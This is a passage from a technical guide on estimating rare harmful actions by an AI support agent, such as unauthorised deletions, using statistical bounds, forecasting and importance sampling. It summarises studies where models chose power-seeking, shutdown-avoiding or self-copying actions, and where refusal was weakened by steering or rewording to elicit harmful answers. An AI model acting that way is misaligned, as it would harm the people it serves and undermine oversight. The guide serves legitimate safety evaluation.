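It is 0 if every task has the same failure rate and 1 if each task either always fails or never does. For rare failures, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that a second run of a task fails, given that a first run of it has failed. With $N$ tasks and $m$ runs of each, the design effect $D$ is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the measured rate. Dividing the number of runs by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information:

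$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{D}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$ and ten runs per task, $D$ is 3.7, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 811 independent runs. The upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 270, or 740 deletions a day. When no run fails, this method is slightly conservative, because the 3,000 runs are at least as likely to reveal a rare failure as $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent runs would be.

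More repeats would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $N/\rho$ as $m$ grows, which here is 1,000. The team cannot use this method to claim a rate below about 1 in 330, however many times it runs its 300 tasks.

Measured correlations are often large enough to matter. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA. At those values, ten repeats of a task give as much information as between 2.7 and 1.3 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues view a high correlation favourably because it means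 that an agent behaves consistently on each question, but it is a problem for a team counting runs because repeating a task then reveals little new.

Those correlations describe task success, and harmful actions may cluster more or less than successes do. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) offers some direct evidence. Researchers put versions of the model Mistral-Large through ten workplace scenarios, such as a contaminated batch of goods or a delayed product recall, and ran each scenario 240 times. One version authorised the harmful act in 55% of runs in one scenario and 96% in another. The ten rates imply a correlation of about 0.13, so the 2,400 runs provide about as much evidence about new scenarios as 75 independent runs would. However, the researchers chose the scenarios to tempt the agent, and actions this common are a weak guide to clustering among rare deletions.

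The same arithmetic applies to repeated grading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark VerifyBench, ten ratings of one item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Asking a grader ten times whether a deletion was authorised is therefore little better than asking once.

Tasks can also be related. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) examined mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. If the support team writes 30 scenarios and has a model reword each one ten times, it should treat the scenarios as the tasks and the rewordings as repeats.

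Published safety results often omit the information needed for these corrections. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by several AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's figure counted tasks, and the model had 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30 with the difficulty of the challenge. None of these counts can be used as $n$ in the rule of three. A reported rate of "0%" with no count is even less informative, because it may be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

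### Whether to add tasks or repeats

Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into a part due to differences between tasks and a part due to differences between runs of the same task:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}$$

If the total number of runs, $Nm$, is fixed, the second term stays the same however the runs are divided among tasks, and only more tasks can shrink the first. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and there are 400 runs in total. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each. The ideal test for estimating the overall failure rate therefore runs each task once and draws a new task from real traffic for every run.

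Tasks cost money, though. A test of the support agent needs a simulated customer, a database with suitable records and a definition of what the customer has authorised. If a new task costs $c_t$ and each run costs $c_r$, the number of repeats that gives the lowest variance for a given budget is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If creating a task costs as much as 20 runs and $\rho$ is 0.3, the best choice is about seven runs per task. Repeats are also the only option once the team has used every task it has, and they are the right way to investigate a task that looks dangerous. If the agent wrongly deletes the record in 10% of attempts at a certain merger request, 29 runs of that request have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongful deletion.

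The team can't measure $\rho$ when it sees no failures, because every task then has an observed failure rate of zero and the formula for $\rho$ becomes zero divided by zero. The upper bound from 300 tasks with ten clean runs each therefore depends heavily on what the team assumes about $\rho$.

| Assumed $\rho$ | Effective sample size | Upper bound | Deletions a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
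| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 1 in 530 | 380 |
| 0.3 | 811 | 1 in 270 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 1 in 180 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |

The team can take a value for $\rho$ from something it has seen more often, such as deletions that the permission check blocked, wrong refunds, or failures of earlier versions. Qiu gives some grounds for using earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from a small number of software projects, data from 10 submitted agents predicted to within 3% the typical effect of using fewer projects for 119 other agents. But those were ordinary failures to fix faults. If wrongful deletions come from a few unusual requests, they may cluster much more than wrong refunds do. A team with no evidence should assume that $\rho$ is 1 and count tasks rather than runs.

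Runs of different tasks can also fail together, for instance because they share a corrupted database or a faulty server. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how conventional software sometimes fails in clusters because a first error damages its internal state, or because conditions stay difficult for a while. Salako and Zhao found that, for an assessor who doubts that runs are independent, a long record with no failures in some cases justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. This is possible because strongly correlated runs can also produce a long string of successes. To reduce the risk of runs failing together, the team can reset the database between runs and spread the test over several days and servers.

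### The reasoning on self-driving cars

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI agents existed, and self-driving cars became the best-known case. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. The US traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

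That is the easiest version of the question. If the cars' true death rate equalled that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer, which would take the same fleet about five centuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence as well. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the zero-failure distances for them were only 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles.

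A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so 300,000 runs might take hours instead of years. It is harder to find enough distinct, realistic tasks and enough people to check the results. Repeating 300 tasks a thousand times each would give the required 300,000 runs, but the effective sample size would still be about 1,000 at $\rho = 0.3$. If a rate is too low to bound even with plenty of tasks, a team would have to extrapolate beyond the runs it has made, which requires further assumptions.

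### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three ignores what the team knew before testing, which seems wasteful if, for example, engineers have thoroughly checked the software that blocks unauthorised deletions. Bayesian methods can use such knowledge by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95% confidence" also has a different meaning in the Bayesian method. In the rule of three, it means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test runs without a failure. In the Bayesian method, it means there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, given the prior and the results.

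Few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient prior. When the test contains no failures, the answer can depend heavily on that choice. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some goal $\varepsilon$, and a floor below which no real system's failure rate could go. The method then considers every prior that fits those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

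After $n$ clean runs, the worst case puts all of the confidence $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit $p$, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND question, setting a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million, so the method can also lengthen a test.

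The same calculation works for the support agent. The limit $p$ is 1 in 100,000, and the team might set itself a goal $\varepsilon$ of 1 in a million. Setting the expression above equal to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 19-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p-\varepsilon}$$

If the team is 90% confident beforehand that the agent meets the goal, it needs about 83,000 clean runs, compared with 327,000 at 50% confidence and 571,000 at 10%. The rule of three requires 300,000, so the prior shortens the test only if the team starts out more than about 56% confident. No number of clean runs will support a claim stricter than 1 in a million, because the team stated no belief about rates below its goal.

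Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simple safety components that engineers can verify by conventional means, and from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. In the support agent, the permission check could be one such component. If the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion in 1 of every 1,000 runs, then to reach the goal the check must stop 99.9% of those attempts. The check is ordinary software, so the team can test it separately. A general feeling that the new model is good would not justify 90% confidence, and the team can't count the same test runs as both prior evidence and new evidence.

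A single failure greatly increases the number of runs this method requires. Suppose the team also states that the true rate cannot be below one in a billion. One unauthorised deletion during the test then raises the requirement from 83,000 runs to about a million. This is because the least favourable prior now places the 90% at one in a billion. A deletion would be very unlikely at that rate, so seeing one shifts most of the belief to rates above the limit. Under the exact bound, one deletion raises the requirement only from 300,000 to 474,000.

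The team might prefer to fix the fault that caused the deletion and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite Littlewood and Wright's earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. In their example, an assessor wants about 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. Under one of the conservative priors they examined, the figures are about 39,000 and 59,000.

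### What the previous version's record can contribute

The current version may have completed millions of runs by the time a candidate arrives, and an assessor may want to count them towards the candidate, particularly when the update is small. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the conservative method to updates by adding one more number, the assessor's confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one.

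Suppose the support agent's current version has just met the limit, with 90% prior confidence and 83,000 clean runs. If the team were certain that the candidate is no worse, those runs would count in full and the candidate would need none of its own. If the team is 99% sure, the candidate needs about 24,000 clean runs. If the team is 80% sure, it needs about 219,000, far more than the 83,000 it would need if the team simply had 90% prior confidence in the candidate itself. The other 20% is the chance that the update made the agent worse, and runs of the old version can't rule that out, however many there are.

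Zhao and colleagues found that when $\varphi$ is below 1, extra clean runs of the old version at first reduce the testing that the new version needs but eventually increase it. The increase occurs because the least favourable explanation of an extremely long clean record is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not.

The result therefore depends on $\varphi$, which is hard to justify. An organisation could look at how often its past updates made deletions more common, but a rise in such a rare action can easily go unnoticed. A downward trend in failures is not enough either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve on average while some updates make it worse, and that a forecast based on the trend would not reflect a bad update until failures began to appear. 99% confidence may be reasonable for a reworded greeting, but it seems hard to defend for a change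 of model, which can alter the agent's behaviour on any task.

The current version's record can still help in designing the candidate's test and serve as the baseline for comparing the two versions. It shows what customers ask for, which requests have led to blocked or completed deletions, and how strongly those deletions cluster by task. If the update doesn't change the permission check, earlier evidence about the check also still applies, provided the candidate sends the check only kinds of request it has handled before.

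## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

A team that only counts deletions needs about 300,000 runs without one to support a limit of 1 in 100,000, because each run records only whether a deletion happened. Other methods get more information from each run. One measures how likely each test task is to cause a failure, then extrapolates from the most dangerous tasks to worse ones that the test did not include. Another deliberately makes failures more common, then adjusts the estimated rate to correct for this. Both methods need fewer runs, but they rely on assumptions that the team has to be able to defend.

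### Forecasting from the most dangerous tasks

Each task has its own failure probability $p_i$, the share of runs that would fail if the agent attempted that task repeatedly. Two merger requests might each pass a single test run even though one has a failure probability of 1 in 50 and the other 1 in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call $p_i$ the elicitation probability of a query and find that its largest values across a set of queries grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises.

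Their method first converts each measured probability into a score:

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

The score rises with the probability. It is −2.63 for 1 in a million, −2.22 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.37 for 1 in 2. The method then takes the ten highest scores. For each, it finds the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score at least that high, and it fits a straight line to the logarithms of those shares:

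$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which converts back into a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest values in big samples from many kinds of data follow one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, $\ln S$ falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this distribution but no proof, so the line has to be justified by how well it predicts.

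Suppose the support team measured deletion probabilities for 1,000 tasks and found the first two values in the table. For simplicity, the line runs through two points instead of ten. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then moves the probability's exponent a third closer to zero, from −6 to −4 to −2.67.

| Share of tasks | Deletion probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
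| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the agent attempts $n$ tasks once each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Jones and colleagues calculate this total risk by drawing $n$ probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the line for the rarest. In the example, the overall failure rate is about 1.3 per million runs, and a day of 200,000 runs has a 23% chance of including at least one wrongful deletion. More than 90% of that rate comes from tasks rarer than 1 in 1,000, so most of the estimate is extrapolated.

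The forecast is also sensitive to the few scores that determine the line. If the second measurement were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast rate would be nearly 8 per million, six times higher and close to the owner's limit of 10 per million.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues ran their largest tests on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, they had a model write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information. They then measured the tested model's probability of giving one fixed harmful answer. This takes little compute because a single pass through the text gives the probability of the whole answer. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

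When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% did. But the average error across settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands.

The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler model that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Underestimates are a problem for a release gate because they make a version look safer than it is. The method's forecasts of total risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, while the simpler model's were off by a factor of more than 300.

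A second set of tests more closely resembled an agent's decisions. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two written actions, one of which was a misaligned choice to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice across all the instructions. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler model, and theirs were too low 24% of the time. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful, the errors were 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the simpler model. Jones and colleagues caution that a single choice between two written options may not reflect what a model does when it is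 free to act.

In every test, the evaluation queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same pool, and the second set was at most about a thousand times larger than the first. No test was a forecast of a real release, where customers change what they ask and attackers adapt. Newer models have also replaced all those tested. The results are fair evidence that the method can extrapolate a hundredfold when the mix of tasks is stable, usually to the right order of magnitude. They are weak evidence of how well it would work for a new feature that brings in new kinds of request.

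### Making failures common and then correcting for it

Forecasting requires a failure probability for each task, and there may be too few ordinary runs to measure one. The team could provoke the agent until it deleted something, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure does not give its probability. Importance sampling provokes failures in a way that lets the team estimate how often they would occur naturally.

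Suppose a certain merger request leads to a wrongful deletion in 1 of every 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would probably contain none. The team therefore alters the model so that it deletes the record in 20% of runs, and 1,000 runs now contain about 200 deletions. If the alteration made every route to a deletion 2,000 times as likely, each observed deletion should count as 1/2,000 of a deletion. The estimate is then

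$$\frac{200 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000}}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

with a standard error of about 6% of its value. Matching that precision with ordinary runs would take 2.5 million of them.

In general, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the real model produces run $x$, let $q(x)$ be the probability that the altered model does, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the run contains a failure and 0 if not. From $N$ runs of the altered model, the estimate is

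$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

This estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the real one can. Its precision depends on how evenly the alteration raises the probabilities of those failures. Suppose a deletion can happen because the agent confuses the two accounts or because it mistakes a complaint for a request to delete, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The alteration raises the first probability to 20% but lowers the second to 1 in 100,000. In a test of 1,000 runs, there is about a 99% chance that only the first kind of deletion would appear, and the estimate would then be about half the true rate. Otherwise, a single deletion of the second kind would have a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The estimate would have a larger variance than one from 1,000 ordinary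 runs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made their altered models by steering, which meant finding a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and weakening it while the model ran. To keep the altered models close to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities or switched back to the original model partway through the answer. They used a tenth of the test queries to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

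The experiments used five fairly small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests, with another model as the grader and 10,000 ordinary samples per request as the reference. The steered models gave estimates that matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The reference is itself weak at that level, since 10,000 samples would contain one harmful answer on average, and there is no direct check on much lower estimates.

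Testing one answer per request can also miss harmful behaviour that appears in repeated sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always chose the highest-scoring token, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 ordinary random samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Two versions of an agent could likewise get the same score on a test with one run per task and still differ in their rare failures.

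Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, later tested this method with 1,024 samples per request. On three categories of harm with Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high, with the largest error in the rarest category. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and repeated each estimate only five times. Estimates with errors of this size would be adequate for a gate whose limit is ten times the estimate, but useless for one that has to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 150,000.

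They also found that the weighted samples work poorly for a broader definition of failure. In a test on toxic stories, the error grew from 3% to 58% as they lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, because the altered model had mostly produced the most extreme cases. If the support agent's owner later decided that deleting a duplicate record without confirmation also counts as a failure, the team would probably need a new altered model and new runs.

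Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to study the effect of wording. They had a model write 25 neutral rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the most harmful rewording. The first figure is too low to confirm with ten thousand samples, but ordinary sampling supported the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per request, Llama gave a harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of their worst rewordings.

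For the support agent, a tiny failure probability on one phrasing of a merger request is therefore weak evidence about other phrasings. Rephrasings don't count as independent tasks, but they can reveal risks that repeating one phrasing would miss. They should come from real customers where possible, because the failure rate depends on how often customers use the dangerous phrasings.

### What changes with long runs and tools

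*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this field as still at an early stage. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues tested an agent that used tools.

The first step in forecasting is to estimate each task's deletion probability, $p_i$, which is difficult for agents. Jones and colleagues could measure tiny probabilities because they looked for one fixed text. An agent can reach a deletion through many sequences of tool calls, so the team has to estimate $p_i$ by repeating each task. A task with a deletion probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually show no deletions in 300 runs, and an observed rate of zero gives a score of minus infinity. Jones and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. When the worst query's probability exceeded one half, the method had predicted this 75% of the time. But those behaviours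 were far more common than wrongful deletions can be allowed to be.

Luck can also distort the top ten scores. Suppose 1,000 tasks all have the same failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and the team runs each one 100 times. About 95 tasks will fail at least once, and about five of those will fail at least twice. The ten highest scores will come from tasks with observed failure rates of 1% or 2%, which are ten or twenty times the true rate. Rerunning those tasks and using only the new results would remove most of this error. The team could also forecast a more common event, such as deletion attempts that the permission check blocks, and separately measure the share of attempts that get through.

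Importance sampling requires the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ for the entire run. The customer's replies and the tools' results have unknown probabilities of their own, but these cancel if customers and tools respond to the altered model exactly as they would to the real one. What remains is a product over the $L$ tokens that the model wrote:

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{p(x_t \mid \text{everything before } t)}{q(x_t \mid \text{everything before } t)}$$

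Angell and colleagues propose a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user but did not test it. The formula requires the probability of every token under both models, including tokens in any reasoning the model writes before it acts. Steering also requires access to the model's internals. A company that rents its model from a supplier often has neither the probabilities nor that access.

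Full access would not solve the problem of length. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that modest mismatches at each token accumulate over a run. As an illustration, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective sample size of $N$ runs is then about

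$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx N e^{-0.0025L}$$

A thousand runs give an effective sample size of about 880 when each run is 50 tokens long, and 82 when each is 1,000 tokens long. At 10,000 tokens, a length that is not unusual for an agent, one or two runs would dominate the estimate. Switching back to the original model early in each run makes the probability ratio for every later token exactly 1, but this helps only if using the modified model briefly is enough to cause the failure.

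Yang and colleagues trained their altered models directly and tested them on outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. For events such as the appearance of a particular word, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, their method on GPT-2 Small used less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling would need, even counting training. The saving was at best 35-fold when the event required three words in a set order, and 11-fold when the three could come in any order. For the most common of these combined events, the method used more computing than ordinary sampling. A wrongful deletion is more like the combined events, since the agent has to find a record, call the tool and get past the permission check.

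Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights can pass the usual checks even when the altered model has missed whole routes to failure, as in the example with two routes to a deletion. The estimate is then typically too low. When the weights are stable, a high estimate is therefore a good reason to hold a candidate, but a low estimate is a much weaker reason to ship it.

### Methods that need no token probabilities

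The team can apply importance sampling to the choice of tasks instead of to the model's words. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does something similar for robots, drawing test scenarios from an altered distribution and weighting the results. One robot's estimated failure rate in the paper is about 3.6 in 10,000, so uniform sampling would need about 280,000 simulated attempts to produce 100 failures.

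The agent described earlier wrongly deletes a record in 1 of every 2,000 requests to close an account, and these requests make up 2% of its traffic. If the team makes them half of a 20,000-run test, it will see about five wrongful deletions. Counting each as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, of a deletion gives the correct overall rate of 1 in 100,000. A test of the same size with the ordinary mix of requests would contain 0.2 deletions on average. The weights depend only on shares of traffic, which the team can measure. But even if none of the other 10,000 runs fails, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 on all other requests, so this method gives precise estimates only for the kinds of request the team already knows are risky.

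Another approach breaks a rare failure into more common stages. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, describe how engineers estimate the chance of a structural failure by multiplying the probabilities of a series of nested events, each of which includes the next:

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

By the paper's calculation, this method needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000, while direct sampling needs about 10 million to get within 10%. The paper tests the method on image recognition and on the internal activity of a safety classifier.

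Suppose the support agent opens the wrong customer's record in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and then deletes that record 1 time in 100. In 50,000 runs, it would open the wrong record about 50 times. The team could save the conversation, the database and the simulated customer at each of those 50 points, then continue from each point 100 times. These 5,000 continuations would contain about 50 deletions, while the original 50,000 runs would contain half a deletion on average. Continuations from the same saved point resemble one another, so the effective sample size depends mainly on the 50 starting points.

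The method of Liu and colleagues automates this copying. It pauses a batch of partial outputs at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies outputs from the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the rest, adjusting the outputs' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average however the groups are formed. With Llama-3.1-8B, a version that uses the model's internal activity to form the groups gave average estimates that missed the reference by 14% to 26%. A version that used only the grader's score missed by 32% to 61%, but a team could run it on a rented model if the supplier let them resume partial outputs.

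The choice of stages matters as much as the arithmetic. If the agent also deletes the right customer's record without permission, a count that starts from wrongly opened records will miss those deletions. Starting from every opened record would catch both kinds, but the agent opens records in so many runs that this would save the team very little.

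## Testing whether an update is worse than the current version

A candidate can meet the owner's limit of one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 runs and still be worse than the version customers have now. If the current version makes one unauthorised deletion in a million runs, a candidate exactly at the limit would make them ten times as often. It might also leave more requests unresolved. The gate must therefore compare the candidate with the current version as well as check it against the limit.

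### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the team runs each version 100 times. The current version resolves the customer's request in 90 runs and the candidate in 84. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of one in twenty. But the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from an improvement of 3 percentage points to a drop of 15, so the candidate could be failing 15 more customers in every hundred.

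If a release gate passes every update that shows no statistically significant difference from the current version, teams have an incentive to test very little, because small tests often miss real differences. Safety reports for leading models still use this wording. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a worse score on hateful image requests as "not statistically significant", which by itself doesn't show how much worse the model might be.

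A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest worsening it will tolerate. If $d$ is the candidate's true failure rate minus the current version's, the test starts by assuming an unacceptable worsening and requires evidence against it:

$$H_0: d \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: d < \Delta$$

The candidate passes if the upper limit of the 95% interval for $d$ lies below $\Delta$. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. With a margin of 3 points, each of the two approaches can pass a candidate that the other fails.

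| 95% interval for the fall in success (points) | Test for a difference | Non-inferiority test, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 15 | No significant difference | Not passed; more runs needed |
| −1 to 2 | No significant difference | Passed |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Significantly worse | Passed |
| 4 to 9 | Significantly worse | Not passed; worsening exceeds the margin |

Shipping in the third case can make sense if the candidate has other advantages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives lower cost and simpler implementation as examples.

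Medical researchers use the same method to test gentler treatments. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers set a margin of 8 points, found a difference of 0.1 points (90% interval −3.8 to 3.9), and accepted the treatment as non-inferior.

Studies of agents often have too few tasks to establish non-inferiority. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared two agents in 90 pairs of runs on only 15 tasks. The average difference in score was zero, with an interval from −0.089 to 0.100. The researchers concluded that the test was too small to establish non-inferiority with a margin of 0.10. Two repeats of one configuration had given differences of −0.133 and +0.133. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on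 three model families all passed a rule based only on the observed difference. For one of them, the lower confidence limit was still a fall of 0.05, so the researchers did not count it as non-inferior.

Each type of failure needs its own margin. A three-point margin may be reasonable for unresolved requests, but for unauthorised deletions it would permit 6,000 more a day. Small losses also add up. If ten updates in a row each lose one point and pass a two-point margin, the agent ends up ten points worse. The team can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, or by setting a minimum success rate.

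### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two versions' true rates of success, or of some harmful action, and let $\delta$ be the difference between them. The number of independent runs needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $1-\beta$ is the power, and each $z$ is a point on the standard bell curve. For a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. To detect a fall in success from 90% to 85%, the team needs

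$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09+0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

runs per version. To detect a harmful action doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.000999+0.001996)}{0.001^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

The second test needs so many more runs because almost all of its information comes from the failures. On average, 23,500 runs would contain about 24 failures at the lower rate and 47 at the higher one.

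For a non-inferiority test, $\delta$ becomes the margin minus the true worsening, so a candidate that is slightly worse but still acceptable needs a larger sample than one that is equally good.

| What the team wants to do | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall in success from 90% to 85% | 680 |
| Pass an equally good candidate (both 90%), 3-point margin | 1,570 |
| Pass a candidate that is 1 point worse, 3-point margin | 3,690 |
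| Pass a candidate that is 1 point better, 3-point margin | 840 |
| Detect a harmful action doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Detect a harmful action doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

The last row requires eight times as many runs as the 300,000 clean runs that would show the candidate meets the owner's limit. For deletions this rare, the team can test the candidate directly against the limit and compare how often each version attempts deletions that the permission check blocks. If these attempts occur in 1 of every 1,000 runs, testing each version 23,500 times gives an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

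Using the current version's past record as the baseline can reduce the number of new runs needed. If millions of past runs have established its rate of attempts as 0.1%, detecting a doubling takes about 9,900 runs of the candidate. But any difference between the test tasks and past traffic would then look like an effect of the update. Running both versions in the same test avoids that problem. All these figures assume that the team analyses the results once, after the planned number of runs, since checking them as they arrive requires a different statistical test.

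### Running both versions on the same tasks

If the two versions run different tasks, one may do worse because its tasks were harder. Giving both versions the same tasks removes this source of variation.

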